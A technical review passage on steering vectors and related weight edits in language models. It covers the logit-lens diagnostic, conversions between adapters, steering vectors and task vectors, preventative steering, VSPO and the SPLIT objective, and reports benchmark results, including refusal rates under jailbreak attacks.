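In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicts the effect of steering with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer. Accuracy is how often the correct next token then ranks first. Across 24 two-class concepts, accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of between 0.86 and 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. For continents, accuracy peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the target token's probability by 0.77 in Llama 8B. For odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering had almost no effect.

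The logit lens also helps to choose a layer. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network recovered more than 70% of the correct answers in each of Billa's five larger groups of questions, but the logit lens recovered none, and steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the logit lens also recovered correct answers.

Billa concludes that a difference of means works when the logit lens can decode the concept, that a nonlinear method may work when only the trained network can, and that no method works when neither can. The last claim is too strong, because adding the output embedding of "Paris" just before the unembedding makes "Paris" more likely on any prompt, regardless of what the model has learned. The diagnostic probably also underrates middle layers for trained vectors. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained in middle layers did better than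 those in the last layer, because later layers could transform the added constant into something more useful. Billa's main tests all involve a single next token. When the concept groups differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

### Choosing a method from 200 contrast pairs

Suppose a developer has 200 contrast pairs for some trait and wants to choose between a steering vector, a projection edit and training. A sensible procedure is to set aside 50 pairs for testing and use the other 150 to compute the following at a few candidate layers:

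- the ratio R
- the cosine between the mean differences of two random halves of 75 pairs
- the share of the differences' squared length along their top two SVD directions, after removing the direction of common words as in ProFS

The developer then adds the mean vector at several multipliers. For each one, they record the preference and utility log-odds on the 50 test pairs and the share of pairs that move the wrong way. Three invented cases show how the results could guide the choice.

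| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Cosine between halves | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.82 |
| Share along top two directions | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Test pairs that move the wrong way | 12% | 50% | 40% |
| First method to try | steering vector | projection edit | training |

In case A, the differences agree well enough for a constant to work. In case B, they lie mostly along two directions, but their signs cancel (150 random directions would also give R ≈ 12). A projection edit ignores signs, so it can still remove those directions, provided the aim is to reduce something. The developer should also check whether someone has mixed up the labels. In case C, the mean is reliable but fits few individual pairs. Training a steering vector first makes sense, because a fitted constant can work where an average fails. If that isn't enough, the developer can move on to LoRA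 or DPO.

The thresholds have very uneven support. The values of 2 and 4 for R describe the best and worst data sets at one layer of one 2023 model, and nobody has tested them as cut-offs. Bhattarai and Alhanai found correlations that justify using R or mean alignment to rank layers and traits, but these don't establish a threshold. The cosine between halves rests on ordinary sampling theory, so a high value is good evidence that more pairs of the same kind won't change the vector much, but it doesn't show that the vector works. The share along the top directions has no established threshold, and the evidence that projection edits tolerate swapped labels covers only toxicity.

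The test pairs deserve the most weight because they measure behaviour directly. In the six most steerable of the 36 data sets, about 10% to 23% of questions moved the wrong way. With only 50 test pairs, however, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it can't be distinguished from chance. The multiplier has no universal limit, so the developer has to look for the point where utility starts to fall faster than preference rises. The developer should also read some free-form answers there, because the reference answers capture only part of what makes an answer good. For a projection edit, the equivalent check is perplexity on ordinary text.

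None of these studies shows that the statistics predict how a vector behaves on new tasks, so if users will send other kinds of prompts, some of the test pairs should come from those prompts.

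## Whether a solution found with one method can be carried over to another

If two methods are equivalent, a solution found with one should still work when converted into the other's form. Conversion is a stricter test of the correspondences than comparing two separately trained solutions. In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers converted adapters into steering vectors and steering vectors into weight edits, and also used steering to improve training.

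A solution is a particular vector or weight change, and it transfers if the model still behaves as intended after the solution is converted for use with the other method. It can transfer even when the explanation of why it works is wrong, for example about which attention heads produce a trait.

### From trained adapters to steering vectors

Suppose a developer has trained several LoRA adapters, each for one behaviour, and multiplies adapter k by a strength s_k. Let h′(x, s) be a layer's output for the input x. For small strengths,

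h′(x, s) ≈ h′(x, 0) + Σ s_k ∂h′/∂s_k(x, 0)

Each derivative is a vector that one could add to the layer's output, but it depends on x. *First-Order Steering* averages it over M inputs to get a constant:

v_k = (1/M) Σ ∂h′/∂s_k(x_m, 0)

These vectors are the columns of the average Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the strengths. To combine behaviours, an operator multiplies each column by the corresponding strength and adds the results.

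The conversion makes two approximations. Dropping the higher-order terms causes an error of at most

½ ‖s‖² Σᵢ sup ‖Hᵢ‖_F

where Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the i-th entry of h′ with respect to the strengths, and sup picks its largest norm between 0 and s. Averaging causes a second error. The mean squared distance between the individual Jacobians and their average is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the data and Q limits how fast the Jacobian changes with the input. Both bounds assume that h′ is smooth, and the experiments don't compare either one with a measured error.

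A one-dimensional example separates the error of the first-order approximation from the error of averaging. Let h′ = (1 + s)²x, with inputs 1 and 3 in the data. At s = 1, the adapter adds 3 and 9 to the outputs. The derivatives with respect to s at s = 0 are 2 and 6, so the first-order approximation falls short by a third for both inputs. Averaging then gives a vector of 4, which is too large for input 1 and too small for input 3. At s = 0.1, the first-order approximation is nearly exact (0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.21 and 0.63), but the averaged vector still adds 0.4 to both outputs.

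The experiments used adapters for three writing habits: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table gives the percentage of answers with each habit, averaged over every combination of habits that includes it. The vectors acted in every layer.

| Model and form | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, adapters | 82.8 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
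| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, vectors | 69.8 | 89.2 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B, adapters | 77.5 | 91.2 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| Mistral 7B, vectors | 0.3 | 64.1 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, adapters | 62.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, vectors | 0.3 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 33.7 |

Most of the effect remains on Qwen, but less than half remains on the other two models. Even these shares may be overestimates, because the unmodified models probably use bullet points fairly often. One of the other steering methods had almost no effect on analogies, yet about a third of its answers had bullet points.

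Averaging probably causes much of the loss. A good analogy depends on the question, so a constant vector should work less well for analogies than for bullet points, and on Mistral and Gemma it does. Errors may also build up across layers, since each vector is computed from the original model's activations but added to activations that earlier vectors have already shifted. On Mistral, steering one layer worked better than steering all of them (40.7% versus 32.6%). Adding each input's own derivative instead of the average would show how much of the loss comes from averaging.

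Combining habits requires more than adding vectors if the adapters interact. The paper's HeRD-Merging method trains a correction for every pair and larger group of adapters:

ΔW(s) = Σ s_k ΔW_k + Σ_S η_S (Π_{t in S} s_t) R_S

Each R_S is a low-rank matrix for one group S. Training chooses these matrices so that the merged model's token probabilities match a blend of the separate models' probabilities. A second stage chooses the weights η_S, partly to keep the second derivatives small. Each correction then gets its own steering vector, which acts only when all the habits in its group are on. Using these vectors in every layer raised the average from 76.4% to 81.2% on Qwen but by less than 3 points on the other models. The method also scales badly, since three adapters need four corrections but ten would need 1,013.

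In a separate comparison at a single layer, vectors from HeRD-Merging averaged 46.4% across the three models, compared with 27.4% for the difference of means and 30.3% for the best other method. All the methods used the same data, but the other methods used settings recommended in their original papers, which may not suit these tasks. None of the other methods trained a vector directly by gradient descent, so the result doesn't show that training an adapter first has any advantage over doing so. The scores also measure only whether a habit is present, not answer quality.

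### From a steering vector to edits of selected components

*Steer2Edit* goes in the opposite direction, from steering vectors to weight edits. It computes a difference of means v for the attention output and the MLP output of every layer, then edits the components that write to those outputs. These components are each attention head's output matrix and each MLP neuron's column of W_d. Each gets a rank-one change, ΔW = λukᵀ, derived in three steps.

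1. The edit should shift the output only along v, whatever the input, so u = v/‖v‖.
2. The component already contributes vᵀWx along v, and the edit should be strongest on the inputs where this contribution is largest. The edit's own effect is proportional to kᵀx, so the method maximizes the absolute correlation between the two. It reaches 1 when k points along Wᵀv, and the method scales k to length 1.
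3. Let g be the cosine between v and the component's average output. The strengths maximize Σ [gλ − ρ(α|λ| + ½(1 − α)λ²)], where ρ penalizes large edits and α favours changing few components.

For positive λ, setting the derivative in the third step to zero gives λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)). Including negative values, the solution is

λ = sign(g) max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

so components whose output is nearly unrelated to v stay as they were.

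Substituting u and k into the edit gives a simpler form:

W + ΔW = (I + cuuᵀ)W, where c = λ/‖Wᵀu‖

With c = −1, this is the projection edit that removes v, so Steer2Edit is an adjustable version of that edit. It multiplies the amount of v that a component already writes, whereas steering adds a fixed amount.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, v = (0, 1) and the average input (3, 4), so that g = 0.8. With ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, λ is 1 and the edit doubles the second coordinate. It shifts the average input by (0, 4), in the direction of v, but leaves (1, 0) unchanged and shifts (1, −1) by (0, −1), away from v. The conversion loses the constant push because its second step makes the edit depend on what the component already does.

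In practice this seems to help. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refuses under two jailbreak attacks, with average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks in brackets. Steering adds the same vectors v in every layer, and its column gives results at the strength that produced the most refusals.

| Model | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66.6 (51.8) | 79.4 (37.9) | 97.0 (35.7) |
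| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9 (76.6) | 85.4 (76.0) | 98.2 (76.0) |

On Llama 2 7B, refusals rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, while accuracy fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The edited model also refused 66.4% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 60.1%. At a strength where steering caused about as many false refusals, it stopped only 60.5% of the attacks.

The edit raised Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 40.3% to 53.1%, but lowered its score on the ordinary benchmarks by 3 points. It also cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning on MATH-500 from about 6,700 tokens to 4,100, but the edited model scored 92.2%, compared with 96.9% for a variant of the edit that hardly shortened the reasoning. By the paper's overall estimate, the edit beats the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length, at equal accuracy on other tasks.

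Steer2Edit and the steering methods used the same data, but Steer2Edit had more settings to tune. Its search covered 125 combinations of three settings, then searched more finely around the best ones, while the steering methods mostly had a single strength to adjust. Steer2Edit also selects which components to change, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison with other selective methods does not isolate the effect of the form of the intervention.

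An ablation that comes closer to doing so kept the chosen components and strengths but set k to the average input, which makes the shift more nearly constant when inputs are similar. On Llama 2 7B, refusals hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. On Llama 3 8B, truthfulness fell by 3 points and accuracy fell from 62.7% to 25.3%. Gemma 2 2B did about equally well with either version. Making the shift depend on the input seems to protect other abilities, at least on some models.

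The paper also compares the edit with supervised fine-tuning, which did no better than steering. This is a weak test of training because the models were fine-tuned only on a small set of answers with the desired trait, whereas the formula used answers with and without it.

It is less certain whether the explanation transfers. The safety and truthfulness edits fall mainly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length spread across many MLP neurons. The paper concludes that this shows which components produce each behaviour. Editing only one kind of component supports the broad division, since attention edits alone gave most of the safety gain and MLP edits alone gave most of the reduction in length. But the method chooses individual heads because their output is similar to v, which does not establish that they cause refusal. For safety, v compares refusals of harmful requests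 with helpful answers to harmless ones, so it mixes the topic with the refusal, and a head could write along v because the text is about something dangerous.

### A steering vector as a task vector

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, convert steering vectors into weight changes that developers can add, subtract and combine as they would task vectors. They start from the SVD of a weight matrix, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, in which the vᵢ are input directions and each σᵢ measures how strongly W responds to one of them. Let s̄ be the steering vector scaled to length 1 and μ the average input to the matrix. The update is

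ΔW = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

and the edited matrix is W + αΔW.

This is another rank-one change, with a strength proportional to qᵀx. The signs in q make every term of qᵀμ positive or zero, so the average input never moves the wrong way. Since the vᵢ are orthogonal and have length 1, ΔW has the same Frobenius norm as W. Setting α = 0.04 therefore changes each matrix by 4% of its norm, so the same setting can be used across layers.

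Inputs far from the average can move the wrong way. If W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and μ = (1, −1), then q = (3, −1). Before multiplying by α, the shift is 4s̄ for the average input, 2s̄ for (1, 1) and −s̄ for (0, 1). The shift always lies along s̄, but the conversion only approximates its size and sign because it uses μ to represent all inputs.

Perin and colleagues applied the update to attention output matrices in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. For subtraction, the prompts told Llama and Qwen to show the trait. The table gives the scores for Llama.

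| Trait and operation | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Trained task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, added | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Hallucination, added | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Sycophancy, added | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Evil, subtracted | 95.4 | 58.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Hallucination, subtracted | 97.5 | 79.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
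| Sycophancy, subtracted | 92.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 32.3 |

The converted vectors are much stronger than steering and come close to trained weight changes or beat them, except when adding evil. MMLU accuracy on Llama stayed within about 0.2 points of the original, while Steer2Edit lowered it by 4 to 6 points. The main loss is in text quality. When the update added hallucination, coherence fell from 90.5 to 73.9 out of 100; with the trained task vector, it was 89.4.

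The effect is also smaller on other kinds of tests. The hallucination update raised Llama's trait score from 17 to nearly 99, but lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 2.6 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

The comparison with steering was uneven because the weight edits covered between 6 and 17 layers and steering acted on one, so Perin and colleagues ran a second test with both methods at layer 16 and a range of strengths. The edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU accuracy. This advantage must come from how the strength varies with the input or from how the researchers scaled it. Perin and colleagues attribute it to storing the change in the weights, but adding α(qᵀx)s̄ to the same output at run time would produce exactly the same model behaviour. Trained task vectors were also at a disadvantage, because Perin and colleagues tried five multipliers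 for their own method but apparently didn't search over multipliers for the task vectors.

If two traits share the same μ, adding their weight changes gives the same result as converting the sum of their steering vectors into a weight change. In practice each trait has its own μ, so the two results are only approximately equal, and the effects on behaviour may not add in the same way.

Subtracting all three traits from Llama at once brought every trait score below 2, with no loss on MMLU or GSM8K. Steering left the three scores between 17 and 56. But the combined edit reduced coherence in the sycophancy test to 61, compared with 90 for the sycophancy edit alone. The traits also overlap, which makes this an easy test of combination. Subtracting hallucination alone lowered Llama's evil score from 95 to 26, and on Qwen it lowered evil slightly more than subtracting evil did. Adding two traits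 at once would be a harder test, but Perin and colleagues only combined edits to suppress traits.

### Steering while the weights train

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use steering vectors to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, such as evil, when it is fine-tuned. Their method, preventative steering, adds the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit training data that exhibit it.

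In a linear layer one can work out the effect exactly. Suppose that the training loss is lowest when the output shifts by cv + w, where v is the trait's vector and w is the useful part of the task. If the developer adds mv during training, the weights only need to learn the rest:

(c − m)v + w

That remains when the developer removes the vector. If m = c, the model learns the task without the trait. A smaller m leaves some of the trait, and a larger one pushes the model below its original level of the trait. The method therefore depends on the correspondence between a steering vector and a bias.

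The same calculation predicts that subtracting cv after ordinary fine-tuning would work as well as preventative steering on training inputs. The two methods can differ on other inputs. If fine-tuning adds little of the trait on a mathematics prompt, for example, subtracting a constant at run time overcorrects. Preventative steering ideally avoids this by keeping the weights from learning the trait.

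The experiments fit this account. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that encouraged evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Steering against the trait after fine-tuning reduced it, but strong steering lowered MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering also limited the trait and preserved accuracy better. Steering a single layer was not always enough when the data was designed to teach the trait. Steering many layers kept the traits near their original level, with MMLU accuracy no lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

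Both cases used the same vectors, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The drawback is that, before training, the developer must know which trait to guard against, have a good vector for it and choose m. A constant vector also can't offset a trait that the data induce to different degrees on different prompts.

### Steered answers as training data

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make rare behaviour appear more often during training, so that reinforcement learning can reward it. The method, Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, modifies GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

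A stronger model first rewrites answers in two opposite styles, for example for an expert and for a schoolchild. The mean difference in activations over 200 such pairs gives the steering vector. During training, the model answers each question under several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. An answer with strength β receives the reward

r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the reward for a correct answer and α sets the importance of the style. The update then makes the high-scoring answers more likely without steering.

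Suppose α = 1, a correct answer earns 1, and only the most strongly steered answer is wrong. The five rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.8. GRPO reinforces the answer at β = 0.15 most and discourages the wrong one, so the model learns as much of the style as it can use without making mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect faster learning. In a simplified problem with a fixed set of possible answers, they derive a number of training steps that is sufficient for each method. Let G be the group size, Δ the smallest gap in total reward between the best answer and any other, γ a measure of how well steering favours the best answer, and λ a constant of the problem that is at least 1. The ratio of the two numbers is

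T_VSPO/T_GRPO = λ√(1 − 1/G) Δ / ((1 − 1/G)Δ + γ)

With G = 8, λ = 2 and Δ = 1, the ratio is 0.65 if γ = 2 but 2.1 if γ is close to zero. Steering therefore helps only if it points clearly towards good answers, and the proof requires this throughout training. The proof also assumes that the unsteered model's probabilities are the exact average of those under positive and negative steering. The ratio is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that either method is faster.

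Zhang and colleagues tested whether VSPO could control expertise, expressed confidence, verbosity and resistance to misleading context on MATH and MMLU-Pro. They report that it gave better control than a reward for the behaviour alone, and that accuracy stayed the same or improved. VSPO also beat fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. This is a fairer comparison because the steering vector gives VSPO information from the stronger model that a plain reward doesn't supply.

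This method carries over the steered model's behaviour but not the vector, because training can use any weight change that makes similar text more likely. It also rewards the steering strength instead of the style of the answer, so an answer gets the bonus even when steering failed. In the published loss, the probability ratios compare old and new versions of the unsteered model, although the steered model wrote most of the answers. The update therefore only approximates the policy gradient that GRPO normally estimates, and the approximation gets worse as steering gets stronger.

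### From an explanation to a training objective

Xu and colleagues carry over an explanation instead of a particular vector. Their training objective, SPLIT, builds on their distinction between preference and utility. Let L₊ and L₋ be the negative log-probabilities of the answers with and without the trait. The loss is

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers likely. The last term pushes the preference log-odds, L₋ − L₊, up to the margin θ.

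While the preference is below the margin, the loss equals (λ₊ + γ)L₊ + (λ₋ − γ)L₋ plus a constant. If γ is larger than λ₋, training makes the answer without the trait less likely. Once the preference reaches the margin, the terms containing γ disappear and training makes both answers more likely. Unlike DPO, SPLIT has no reference model and stops rewarding a stronger preference once the margin is reached.

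Xu and colleagues trained all three forms of intervention with SPLIT, with ordinary next-token training and with RePS. The table gives the overall AxBench scores, out of 2.

| Model and form | Next-token loss | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, local fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, local fine-tuning | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
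| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT has the highest score in four of the six rows, but its lead over RePS is substantial in only two. SPLIT's outputs express the target concept most strongly in all six. A DPO-style loss modelled on BiPO reached only 0.56 to 0.63 on Gemma, compared with 0.50 for the unmodified model. The methods used the same data, but the AxBench scores are based on only 80 test examples, and SPLIT has four settings of its own to tune.

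With SPLIT, the vector does as well as the two weight changes on Gemma and at least as well on Qwen. So an objective inspired by steering can improve weight training too. This is some evidence that all three forms share the trade-off between preference and utility.

The gains don't confirm the manifold part of the explanation, since the loss has no term for a manifold. To test this part, researchers could add a penalty on the distance from ordinary activations and see whether it preserves utility better than a penalty on the size of the shift alone.
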